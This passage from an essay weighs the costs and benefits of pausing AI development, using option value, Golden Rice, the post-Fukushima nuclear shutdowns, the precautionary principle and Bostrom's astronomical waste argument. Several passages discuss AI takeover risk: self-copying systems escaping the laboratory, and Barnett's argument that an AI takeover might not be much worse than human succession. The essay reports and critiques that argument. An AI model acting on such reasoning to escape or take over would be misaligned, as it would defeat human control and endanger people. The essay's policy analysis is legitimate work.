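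At a 5% discount rate, a yearly amount that starts at 1 and grows forever at rate g is worth 1/(0.05 − g) today. The old technology grows at 1% a year, so being able to return to it is worth 25. The numbers below are based on the adoption condition in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024).

| | New technology grows 2% a year | New technology grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being stuck with it after a disaster | −33 | −100 |
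| Total loss, compared with returning to the old one | 58 | 125 |
| Expected loss from a year's use, at a 1% risk | 0.58 | 1.25 |
| Gain from a year's use | 1 | 1 |
| Adopt now? | Yes | No |

Faster growth makes the permanent harm much larger, while waiting a year still means losing only one year's gain. In the right-hand column, the sector should wait until the risk falls below 0.8% a year or the technology becomes more productive. This result depends on the harm being large. If the harm were only 0.5 a year, the sector would still be better off with the new technology after a disaster, and faster growth would be a reason to adopt it sooner.

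Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should usually be slow at first and then speed up. Sectors where misuse would do little harm should start first, and others should follow as the danger comes to seem smaller. Companies will adopt the technology too fast if they don't pay for all the harm they cause. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the remedy their model suggests, a tax on machine learning and limits on its use in particular sectors.

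The model gives only indirect support to a pause in building frontier AI, because it is about using a technology. A government could apply its conclusions and still let companies train whatever systems they liked. Restricting AI sector by sector also wouldn't help much against a system that could kill everyone, since that danger isn't confined to one sector.

### If harms show up only in use

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assume information arrives over time whether or not anyone builds. Acemoglu and Lensman make a similar assumption in their basic model, where using AI more doesn't teach people about its dangers any faster. Gans thinks the case for delay depends heavily on this assumption. If regulators discover harms only by watching people use AI, delay holds up the information as well as the benefits. He concludes that learning of this kind generally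 favors faster adoption, especially if people can stop using AI when something goes wrong.

The history of medicine partly supports him, since the clearest warning about Vioxx came after patients were taking it. The moratorium also partly supports him, because it stopped the most informative experiments. In the valley example, if the botanists could learn about the plant only by watching what happened when the town flooded the valley, waiting would be worth nothing and flooding now would still be worth 10.

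But the town might do better with a small trial. Suppose that flooding a tenth of the valley would give the botanists their answer, provide a tenth of the reservoir's benefits and destroy a tenth of the drug's value. The trial would provide benefits worth 2 this decade, with an expected loss of 3. Next decade the town would have a 75% chance of completing the reservoir, worth 20, and a 25% chance of keeping only the small one, worth 2. The expected total is 14.5, which is better than flooding everything or waiting.

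The scientists at Asilomar chose to resume the experiments on a small scale, in bacteria that would probably die if they escaped, and loosened the rules as the results came in. This approach works only if a small trial stays small. The weakened bacteria made that likely, but an AI system that could copy itself onto other computers might not stay in the laboratory, even if few people were using it.

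Gans's argument is strongest for harms that people can survive and correct, such as fraud or bad medical advice. People could keep learning about these harms during a pause on new frontier systems, because existing systems would remain in use. But they might learn little about dangers that only a more capable system would have. Researchers might have to build such a system to study those dangers, a possibility Bostrom takes seriously in his 2026 model. The timing of a pause therefore matters, since there may be nothing relevant to study before such a system is built, and it may be too late to pause once the system is released.

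In a 1974 letter, Berg and his colleagues proposed experiments to measure the hazards of recombinant DNA and a meeting early the next year to review the evidence. Without a similar plan, supporters of the AI pauses proposed in 2026 can't claim much option value for the delay.

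## Golden Rice and the nuclear shutdowns after Fukushima

Gene splicing, which biologists paused in 1974, later made possible Golden Rice, a crop meant to save children from blindness and death. Its inventors had a prototype in 1999, but hardly anyone eats it today, and some writers hold its opponents responsible for a huge number of deaths. Other writers make a similar accusation against the governments that closed nuclear power stations after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Economists have estimated the harm in both cases, but the reliability of their estimates depends on what would have happened without the delay.

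### Counting the years lost in India

Children need vitamin A for their sight and immune systems, and many who live mostly on white rice don't get enough. TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* cites World Health Organization data showing that the deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, half of whom die within 12 months. The body makes vitamin A from beta-carotene, which rice plants produce only in their leaves. The inventors of Golden Rice, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, added genes that make the plant produce beta-carotene in the grain too, which turns it yellow. They donated the technology for humanitarian use.

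Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India had lost 1.4 million years of healthy life because Golden Rice was delayed by ten years. They relied on an earlier study by the economist Alexander Stein and his colleagues, which found that each year India lost about 2.3 million healthy years to vitamin A deficiency, which killed some 71,600 young children. Using that study's pessimistic scenario, they calculated that Golden Rice would save about 204,000 healthy years annually, or 9% of the total. They assumed that India could have introduced the rice in 2002. At a discount rate of 3%, a program starting that year would save 5.57 million healthy years, about 1.4 million more than the 4.14 million saved by the same program starting in 2012.

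Wesseler and Zilberman describe these years as lost over the past decade, but some of the loss would come later. In their model, farmers adopt the rice gradually, so a program that starts ten years late is still behind in 2015.

They then tried to explain why India had waited. They asked how large a hidden, irreversible cost the government must have feared for waiting to make sense, which is the same kind of reasoning as in the example of the flooded valley. Their answer is

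G = NPV × (μ + (1 − q)h) / (μ + h)

Here NPV is the net benefit of introducing the rice immediately, $2.76 billion if a year of healthy life is valued at only $500. The discount rate μ is about 3%, q is the probability that the fears are unfounded (assumed to be 50%), and h is the yearly chance of finding out (10%). G comes to about $1.7 billion, or 61% of the benefit, so a government that feared a smaller cost should have introduced the rice at once.

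Wesseler and Zilberman treat this sum as a measure of the opposition's power, but the calculation doesn't show that the opposition caused the delay. The formula would still give $1.7 billion if India had waited because the rice grew badly.

Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* soon used the estimate to accuse the rice's opponents, in an argument much like the one Andreessen later made about AI. It claimed that the rice was ready to save millions of lives and lacked only regulatory approval.

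### Whether the rice was ready

The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover think this is wrong. In *Disembedding grain* (2016), they complain that people picture Golden Rice as a generic vitamin tablet in a generic plant, when farmers need a variety that suits their own fields. According to WashU's *Bringing a Superfood Down to Earth*, Golden Rice seeds reached the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines in 2001, and breeders began crossing them with local varieties. More than 14 years later, the best results still yielded less than otherwise identical rice without the new trait, which gives poor farmers little reason to plant them. In a 2020 article quoted in WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*, Stone and Glover call it "silly" to say that the rice was basically ready in 2002.

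The rice that existed in 2002 also had much less beta-carotene than later versions. Different versions contain between 1.6 and 35 micrograms per gram, and the richest date from 2005. A child eating 200 grams a day would get about 0.3 milligrams from the weakest version and 7 from the strongest. In 2017, Haritha Bollinedi and her colleagues reported that when they bred one version of Golden Rice into Swarna, a popular Indian variety, the plants were stunted and yielded far less, because the inserted DNA had disrupted one of the plant's own genes.

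This doesn't fully clear the opponents. Activists wrecked a Philippine test field in 2013, and strict rules can slow the breeding as well as the final approval. For example, Wesseler and Zilberman note that regulators preferred developers to remove certain marker genes, which took much time and effort even though the evidence suggested the genes were harmless. If breeders could have tested many versions outdoors, as they do with ordinary rice, they might have found a good one years earlier. In *Golden Rice*, a reply to their critics, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) stood by their main conclusion, although there they blamed "misguided regulations".

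It's hard to say how long the rules delayed Golden Rice, but the estimated loss depends heavily on the answer. Suppose that without any opposition, Indian farmers would have had a variety worth planting by 2010. The opposition would then be responsible for two of the ten years, and the loss, without discounting, would fall from about 2 million healthy years to 400,000. If no such variety would have existed by 2012 even without opposition, the opposition caused none of that decade's loss.

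Delay also does less harm if people solve the problem another way. In the Philippines, the share of young children with vitamin A deficiency fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008, without Golden Rice.

### Approval and a court order in the Philippines

The Philippines later became the first country to approve Golden Rice for planting. In February 2017, according to the Philippine Court of Appeals, the developers applied to run field trials and sell the rice as food. Genetic Literacy Project's *From potential to progress* (2023) reports that regulators approved it as food in 2019 and for planting in 2021. So approval took about four and a half years, compared with the 16 years between the seeds' arrival and the application. The first harvest, in late 2022, came to just over 100 tons. After milling, that would give about 1,800 children 100 grams a day for a year.

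In April 2024, the Court of Appeals revoked the planting permit after a challenge by Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and others. It cited "conflicting scientific views" and demanded proof of safety before planting could resume. The Inquirer reported that in August the court narrowed its ruling but kept the ban on Golden Rice and on an insect-resistant eggplant. PhilRice, the government institute that helped to develop the rice, appealed to the Supreme Court. According to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, and the ban remained in force.

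The ban hasn't stopped regulators from approving other engineered rice. ISAAA's *Philippines Approves Commercial Propagation of High Iron and Zinc Rice* (2026) reports a permit for a variety meant to reduce anemia and stunting. MASIPAG wants regulators to suspend that variety as well, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*.

The case against the opponents is therefore much stronger for the years since April 2024 than for 2002 to 2012, because the rice existed, farmers had harvested it, and a court stopped them. The harm still depends on how many children would have eaten it. PhilRice hoped Golden Rice would make up 10% of national production, but it was far from that goal. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) describes a survey of 333 Filipino adults whose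 willingness to eat it depended mostly on reliable information and on whether they expected to find it in shops.

The same questions apply to AI. Suppose AI would design a cure in 2030, but the clinics needed to test it wouldn't be available until 2032. Delaying the design by one year wouldn't make patients wait any longer, but delaying it by three years would make them wait an extra year. Slow experiments and trials limit how fast AI can improve medicine, so they also limit how much harm a short pause can do. A longer pause, or one that also discouraged people from building the clinics, could do much more harm.

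### Cold homes in Japan

Nuclear power stations were already running, so they were known to work. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Within 14 months Japan had taken all its other reactors offline. This was a pause, since reactors could restart once they met new safety rules, and the first restarted in 2015. Germany decided to close its reactors permanently. It shut eight of its 17 in 2011 and the last three in 2023.

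Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, studied 21 large Japanese cities. After the shutdowns, power companies that had relied heavily on nuclear energy had to burn more imported fuel, so they raised their prices more than other companies did, by as much as 38% in some regions. The researchers used these differences to estimate how much electricity use fell as prices rose, and how many more people died in very cold weather as a result. They found at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014, or about 320 a year. The cities held 28% of Japan's population, so if people elsewhere responded in the same way, the national figure would be around 1,100 a year.

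In a summary for the Cato Institute, Neidell and colleagues compare these deaths with those from the accident. The evacuation killed an estimated 1,232 people, and projections suggest that radiation will eventually kill about 130. They conclude that halting nuclear power contributed to more deaths than the accident did, though they left this claim out of the abstract of the 2021 journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*.

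They were right to play it down, because closing reactors can't prevent an accident that has already happened. The deaths from the shutdown should be compared with those from the future accidents it made less likely, which the study doesn't estimate. The study therefore can't support the World Nuclear News headline *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*, even if the headline happens to be true. About 90% of the accident's own death toll came from the evacuation, which, like the shutdown, was a precaution.

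In other ways the study probably understates the harm. It covers only deaths caused by higher prices, not those from the pollution of the fuels that replaced nuclear power. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka later found that the government's campaigns to save electricity also raised deaths on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning.

### Coal smoke in Germany

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, first circulated in 2019, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha studied how the closures affected air pollution. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly power plant records and used it to estimate which plants would have run up to 2017 if the closed reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the missing nuclear power. From the extra pollution people breathed and its effect on their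 risk of dying, they estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year. They put the total cost at $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from these deaths. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion.

Unlike the Japanese study, this one also considers the benefits of closing reactors, and it finds that the savings from fewer accidents and less nuclear waste are much smaller than the costs. A rough check supports this. By 2011 there had been two very large accidents at commercial power stations, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 14,500 reactor-years of operation. At that rate, ten reactors would have one accident in roughly 700 years. Even if that accident killed 30,000 people, the average would be about 40 deaths a year.

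The weakest part of the German estimate is its assumption about what would have happened without the phase-out. Jarvis and his colleagues assume that wind and solar power would have grown just as much, but the phase-out may have encouraged Germany to build more of both, which would have displaced some coal. Some of the reactors might also have closed anyway. A 2002 law had already committed Germany to phasing out nuclear power over about two decades, and the government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima.

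Still, only large errors would reverse the result. Germany reduced one danger by increasing another, and could have avoided much of the harm by closing coal plants first. When a government stops something, what replaces it can matter as much as what was stopped. An AI pause in one country might make a catastrophe more likely if companies there followed the rules while less careful developers abroad took the lead. A joint pause by all the leading developers would mostly avoid this problem.

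### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Critics blame the precautionary principle for both the Golden Rice ban and the nuclear shutdowns, but people use that name for very different rules.

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, a lack of proof is no excuse for doing nothing. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Philippines court bungled its interpretation of the precautionary principle* (2024). It bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people object to this, since they buy home insurance without proof that their house will burn down. But the weak form doesn't specify which measures to take, and a measure that does more harm than good isn't cost-effective.

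Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, an activity that might cause serious harm must stop until someone shows that it is safe. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by a group of scientists and activists, comes close to this because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

The Philippine court's demand for proof of safety looks like the strong form of the precautionary principle. The Genetic Literacy Project, which campaigns for biotechnology, published a complaint that the judges had misread the Rio Declaration. They may have, but Philippine judges also have their own rules for environmental cases, under which they must give the benefit of the doubt to people's right to a healthy environment when the science is uncertain. The biotechnology industry would like them to apply the principle differently. According to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law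 II* (2026), ISAAA and the seed company Bayer held a workshop in 2025 at which judges, academics and regulators called for a "risk-based" approach.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that the strong form of the precautionary principle is useless because it forbids everything. It forbids planting Golden Rice, which might harm the environment, and banning it, which might leave children blind. It also forbids running nuclear plants, replacing them with coal, and even doing nothing, because that has dangers too.

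Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice only some of the dangers. They worry most about risks that are easy to picture, and after Fukushima a meltdown was easier to picture than an elderly woman in Sapporo turning down her heater. They also mind losing what they have more than missing out on a gain, and they tend to trust whatever seems natural.

A defender of the strong form might answer that it applies only to new activities, so leaving things as they are is always allowed. This would give definite advice, but it would have let Germany's old coal plants run forever, and it assumes without argument that existing dangers matter less than new ones. Without that limit, the strong form would forbid both building an AI system that might kill everyone and a pause that might lead to patients' deaths, so people on both sides could cite it.

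### Gardiner's narrower rule

In a 2006 paper, *A Core Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend a narrower version of the precautionary principle. He starts with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Maximin is absurd as a general rule, since it would stop people from crossing the road to see their friends. But John Rawls had described conditions in which it is reasonable, and Gardiner limits the precautionary principle to cases that meet them. Some of the options must have unacceptable outcomes, there must be no reliable way to estimate how probable those outcomes are, and the people choosing must care fairly little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, not merely imaginable.

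Without that last requirement, the principle would have the same problem as Pascal's wager, the argument that we should worship God because the possible reward is infinite. Wesseler and Zilberman cite the philosopher Henk van den Belt's reply that a jealous Odin might punish us for worshipping God. Likewise, we can imagine AI destroying the world, but we can also imagine a disaster that only AI could have prevented.

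Gardiner's rule avoids Sunstein's objection because it doesn't apply to most decisions. It wouldn't have required Germany to close its reactors, since we know roughly from experience how often reactors fail, and the cautious choice of closing them led to around a thousand deaths a year. It wouldn't justify banning Golden Rice either, unless opponents could describe a realistic disaster that was worse than leaving children without vitamin A. Sunstein himself accepts a limited principle of this kind for catastrophes.

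AI meets the condition about probabilities better than the other cases do. There is no record of past superintelligences comparable to the 14,500 reactor-years, and informed estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from very low to 50%. This disagreement doesn't prove that every estimate is worthless. Someone with good reason to think the chance is below one in a million could reasonably reject Gardiner's rule and compare expected values instead, but few people on either side can offer reasons that good. The case that the threat is realistic rests on argument and expert judgment, because no AI has come close to killing everyone. That evidence is weaker than a record of accidents but considerably stronger than the evidence for Odin.

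Human extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome, but the cautious option has to be free of such outcomes too. If a pause left humanity unable to stop an engineered plague, or handed the lead to a reckless developer, its worst outcome could also be extinction, and maximin would give no reason to prefer it. Besides pointing out how terrible an AI catastrophe would be, supporters of a pause therefore need to show that pausing wouldn't create a comparable danger.

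The condition that there be little to lose is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. Gardiner requires that the benefits matter fairly little to the people choosing. It isn't enough for the benefits to be small compared with extinction, because then the condition would be met whenever the worst outcome was bad enough, and it would rule nothing out. A healthy 30-year-old might not mind losing much from a two-year pause that left existing AI in use, because life would go on much as before and most of the benefits would still come. But the lost benefits would matter a great deal to someone with a fatal illness that better AI might cure within those two years.

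If AI could do what Amodei predicts, a permanent stop fails the condition for almost everyone, because people would lose decades of medical progress for good. Gardiner's rule therefore gives some support to a pause that is short and doesn't create new dangers of the same size, but very little to a stop. The rule also doesn't determine how long a pause can last before the losses no longer count as small.

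## Nick Bostrom's astronomical waste argument of 2003

The delays described so far harmed people who were alive at the time, such as heart patients waiting for timolol or children who might have eaten Golden Rice. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) instead counted the people who could live around other stars over the next few billion years. He began with what may be the most extreme case ever made for faster technology, then argued that the same reasoning favors caution.

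### Ten trillion lives a second

Stars are shining on planets where nobody lives, and an advanced civilization could use their energy to support a vast number of happy people. If humanity settles space a year later than it could have, it loses a year's worth of that energy for good, along with the lives the energy would have supported.

Bostrom estimates this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He makes two calculations, one assuming that future people would be computer simulations of human minds and the other assuming that they would have ordinary bodies.

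| | Simulated people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People each star could support at once | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at once | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | more than 10¹³ |

The 10²⁵ comes from dividing the computing power that one star might supply, 10⁴² operations a second, by the 10¹⁷ that a human brain might need. The bottom row is based on a life of about a century, or roughly 3 billion seconds. Bostrom rounded up the simulated figure, which is closer to 3 × 10²⁸. Even the lower estimate, over ten trillion lives for each second, is nearly a hundred times the number of humans who have ever lived.

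Bostrom also mentions an estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives a century but sets it aside because it assumes that a civilization could use everything now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing. He doesn't think the exact numbers matter as long as they're huge. Even if the lower figure were a billion times too high, ten thousand lives would still be lost for each second of delay.

Bostrom's argument also depends on some moral assumptions. The future lives have to be worth living, which seems likely for a civilization that can settle galaxies. Their value also has to be additive, so that a happy life doesn't count for less because many others exist or because it comes later. People who aren't utilitarians can accept these assumptions. Someone who values friendship, good character or art, and not just pleasure, could think that more lives containing these things would be better.

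So far this looks like an argument for going as fast as possible, because settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity could.

### From speed to safety

But humanity might never settle space at all. If it dies out first, it loses every second of that future instead of a few. Suppose the settled future would last T years, humanity has a probability p of reaching it, and a delay of D years would raise that probability by Δ. The delay is worthwhile if (p + Δ)(T − D) is greater than pT, which means that the longest worthwhile delay is

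D = T × Δ / (p + Δ)

Galaxies last for billions of years, so T could be a billion years. If a delay would raise humanity's chance of success from 99% to 100%, it is worthwhile as long as it is shorter than 10 million years. If it would raise the chance from 50% to 51%, the limit is nearly 20 million years. This is why Bostrom says cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

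The number of lives lost per second cancels out of the formula because it multiplies both sides equally. A reader who finds 10²⁹ ridiculous can replace it with 10 without changing the comparison, as long as the future is very long and about equally good throughout. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should simply minimize existential risk. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, many people now use his phrase to mean the value lost if humanity never expands into space, rather than the loss from expanding late, which he began with.

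If T is a billion years, a ten-year pause in AI would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good long future by one in 100 million. The cures that people missed during those ten years would hardly affect the result. That makes the argument useful to advocates of delay and alarming to people who care mainly about today's patients.

Bostrom's argument is for safety, though, and delay doesn't always make people safer. If settling space requires advanced AI, a permanent stop would be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would never reach most of its potential. Even a short pause would be a bad idea if it lowered the danger from AI by one percentage point but had a 2% chance of becoming permanent. On Bostrom's view, then, wolajacy's fear that a pause would scare off investors matters much more than the deaths during the pause, if the investors never came back.

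The argument also needs a discount rate very close to zero. At 1% a year, a future of a billion years is worth about as much as 100 years without discounting, so one percentage point of risk justifies a delay of about one year instead of 10 million. At 3%, it justifies about four months. Bostrom says that some discounting wouldn't change his view that the waste is enormous, but the discounting would have to be extremely mild to preserve his conclusion about safety. Jones's economic model is also sensitive to low discount rates. Bostrom's best defense is that utilitarians usually refuse to discount welfare at all, since it's hard to see why a person's pain should matter less because she was born later.

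### If only existing people count

On a person-affecting view, the trillions of unborn people don't count, because preventing someone's existence leaves nobody to be harmed. Bostrom adds that any choice with large effects on the future changes which children people have. If AI arrives ten years late, the people of 2150 will mostly be different people from those who would otherwise have lived, so the delay won't have made any of them worse off.

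Extinction would still be terrible for people alive today. In 2003 it would have taken an average of about 40 years of life from roughly six billion people. Bostrom puts this in the same range as the harm done by poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but wouldn't automatically come before everything else.

That changes if some people alive today might survive long enough to enjoy the settled future. Technology might halt aging within their lifetimes, and Bostrom thinks technological forecasts have been too unreliable for anyone to put the chance below about 1%. A 1% chance of living a billion years equals 10 million expected years, so 40 years is negligible by comparison.

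A person might not be able to get that much good out of a billion years. Bostrom notes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money, so extra resources might soon stop helping. But he suspects that future technology could turn resources into welfare in new ways, for example by greatly expanding people's minds.

If Bostrom is right, existing people could miss this benefit by dying in a catastrophe or by dying of old age before the technology arrives. Someone who counts only existing people therefore has to balance safety against speed, while someone who also counts future people should always choose safety. Bostrom didn't work out this balance in the 2003 paper, but he attempted to in his 2026 model.

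"Astronomical Waste" makes the most famous argument for putting safety first, but it also contains the main argument for moving quickly. Barnett cites it in support of his own case for speed.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Bostrom claims that even the slightest effect on the probability of settling space outweighs any effect on its timing. Taken literally, this would justify disturbing choices. On his biological estimate, a billion years of settlement would contain about 10³⁰ lives, so raising the chance of that future by one in 10²⁰ would be worth 10 billion lives in expectation. It would then be right to let a billion people die for that increase, even though their deaths would almost certainly achieve nothing.

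Philosophers call the willingness to make such trades fanaticism. In an example from *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022), a donor must choose between two charities for a gift of $2,000. One would certainly save a person from malaria. The other would study how to run minds on an exotic form of matter that will be common in the distant future, with a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. In general, fanaticism means that for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make a gamble on it at that probability better than the sure good.

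Most people at first think this must be false. Wilkinson replies that people have terrible intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, some subjects wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. He also answers the philosopher Bradley Monton, who points out that we live only once and so can't expect our long shots to average out. Wilkinson thinks this is a better argument about a person's own life than about morality, because many people make moral gambles and some of these will succeed. That reply is weaker when the gamble risks extinction, because humanity can't make up for extinction by winning other gambles.

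The best argument for fanaticism is that the alternatives are also hard to accept. In a story adapted from Beckstead and Thomas (2023), *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers her ten years instead, with a probability of 99.9%. She accepts, and he offers a hundred years at a probability 0.1% lower than before. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten for a tiny extra risk, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 trades she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any extra life, and she dies that night.

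She can avoid this by refusing a trade at some point, but then she must reject a slightly greater risk however large the prize. Beckstead and Thomas call this "timidity", and they call fanaticism "recklessness". The only other way to avoid it is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

#### The cost of saying no

The usual way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose the value of the world is 100 × N/(N + 1), where N is the number of good lives that ever exist, in trillions. This value can approach 100 but never reach it. We can either add a trillion lives for certain or take a 50% chance of adding four trillion.

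| Lives elsewhere | A trillion more for certain | A 50% chance of four trillion more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 |
| 10 trillion | 91.7 | 92.1 |

The better choice depends on how many people live elsewhere, even in galaxies we can never affect. Wilkinson makes a similar complaint about the past. To decide what to do today, we might first have to find out how well life went in ancient Egypt.

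Another way to be timid is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas point out that creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just under the threshold would then be no better than creating one life with a probability just over it.

#### The cost of saying yes

Recklessness has its own problems, one of which involves a gamble with a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. The gamble is therefore better than any of its possible prizes, and a winner would always want to give back her winnings and play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory either ranks some gamble above all its possible prizes in this way or violates another very plausible principle.

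Reckless people would also become obsessed with infinity. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a wonderful utopia but aren't quite certain that infinite value is impossible. If they were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything on looking for it, even as each attempt failed.

Hedging by giving fanaticism a small chance of being the right theory still leaves us reckless if we combine moral theories by taking a weighted average of the value each assigns. If one theory sets no upper limit on value, the average has no upper limit either. Beckstead and Thomas allow that this may be a reason not to combine theories in that way.

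The arguments for fanaticism do not settle the question either. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds that two of them, including one based on distant places, rely on general principles that contradict fanaticism, though narrower versions of those principles support it. He thinks all the consistent positions are very strange.

This objection matters less for AI. If a pause would lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, or even a tenth of a point, people can take that seriously without being fanatics, because they buy insurance against smaller risks. The objection does apply to the claim that a reduction of one in 100 million would justify a ten-year pause. Even if we ignore tiny probabilities, some of the case for the far future may survive, as the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues, according to a summary of her paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value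 of the Far Future*. Anyone who appeals to Bostrom should therefore say how much safer a pause would make us, since many reasonable people will reject an argument that works for any number above zero.

### Whether AI successors would count

Barnett's point that AI systems could outlive humanity and build their own civilization is also an objection to Bostrom's argument. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would end the future Bostrom hoped for, but AI successors might settle the galaxies themselves. If they were conscious and happy, an impartial utilitarian would count their lives as much as ours. The usual case for delay therefore also has to assume that the human species should continue for its own sake, which Barnett calls speciesism. He thinks an AI takeover would be a disaster for the people it killed but, viewed impartially, might not be much worse than what already happens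 when each generation dies and the next replaces it.

Bostrom's paper supports Barnett more than one might expect. It defines existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI. The lost lives in Bostrom's larger estimate are minds running on computers, so anyone who relies on that estimate can't dismiss AI systems just because they're digital.

Bostrom's simulated people would have experiences like ours because their creators would design them that way, but an AI system that took over the world might have no experiences at all, or miserable ones. One of Barnett's commenters objects that nobody knows how the value of an AI civilization would compare with that of a human one, so Barnett can't call people speciesist and leave them to prove him wrong. Another expects AI systems to care about different things from us, whereas our grandchildren will share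 our genes and much of our culture.

Barnett replies that an AI civilization could turn out far better than ours as well as far worse. He also expects AI systems to inherit something from the human data that developers train them on. He admits that a utilitarian could defend delay by showing that AI systems would lack consciousness, suffer terribly or care less about welfare than humans do. But he has seen few serious attempts to show this, so he prefers to suspend judgment.

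Let s be the expected value of an AI civilization as a share of the value of a human one. If delay lowers the risk of takeover by one percentage point and the future lasts a billion years, the longest worthwhile delay is roughly (1 − s) × 10 million years.

| Expected value of AI successors, compared with a human future | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 million years |
| 90% | 1 million years |
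| 99.9% | 10,000 years |
| 100% or more | none |

Barnett therefore can't defeat Bostrom's argument just by showing that AI successors would probably have some value. Even if their expected value were 99.9% of ours, any delay that people are seriously discussing would be worthwhile. He needs it to be even closer to ours, or greater, and it could be greater if AI systems turned out to be much better than people at living well.

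Someone with no idea which way the comparison goes has one good reason to wait, the option value of staying in control. Humans who keep control can still create large numbers of AI systems if they later learn that such systems can live wonderful lives, but if AI systems take over and turn out to feel nothing, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. This reason depends on humans being willing to share the future once they have the evidence, and their treatment of farm animals gives some reason to doubt that they would be.

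Barnett also doubts that most people care much about the human species. He asks readers to imagine that everyone alive gets another 100 years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and aliens inherit the Earth. In the alternative, everyone gets two years of misery and a painful death, but new humans replace them. He expects most people to prefer the utopia. They probably would, but living people also have far better lives in that case. A better test would make their lives equally good in both cases and change only who succeeds them, and many people might then prefer human successors.

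### Progress that brings the end forward

In Bostrom's argument, the loss from delay depends on when the future ends. He can count each second of delay avoided as a second gained because the stars burn down at the same rate whatever people do. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord asks what happens if progress also brings the end closer.

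He imagines a burst of progress that puts everything, from science to moral norms, a year ahead of where it would have been. Suppose that humanity has five years left, and that quality of life starts at 1 and rises by 1 a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No burst of progress | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Burst, same end date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
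| Burst, end comes a year sooner | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | 14 |

If the end date is fixed, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at a quality they would never have reached. If the end also comes a year earlier, they skip the same year and gain nothing. Life is better in each remaining year, but the total is lower.

An asteroid or the death of the sun would end humanity on a fixed date. The date might instead depend on progress if humanity ran out of resources or invented a weapon that destroyed it. Ord doesn't try to settle which kind of ending is more likely, and he insists that he isn't calling progress bad. He complains that its defenders rarely ask whether it brings the end closer. Historians can show that progress has made life better so far, but we can't tell from that whether it has also shortened the time humanity has left.

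Ord thinks economists have missed the problem because their models often have no end date, so there is always a better year to bring forward. Many models also discount future welfare, which makes an early gain look good even if it leads to a larger loss later. Ord finds it troubling to defend progress by giving little weight to the people who live last.

Applied to AI, Ord's reasoning only slightly supports delay. Suppose that advanced AI will either kill everyone as soon as it arrives or make life ten times better until some fixed date, and that waiting wouldn't change the odds. If AI was going to kill everyone, a one-year delay would give people an extra year of ordinary life. Otherwise, it would replace one of the better years with an ordinary one, losing the value of nine ordinary years. The delay would therefore be worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe were above 90%. A pause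 that doesn't make AI safer is very hard to justify, even if AI is quite dangerous.

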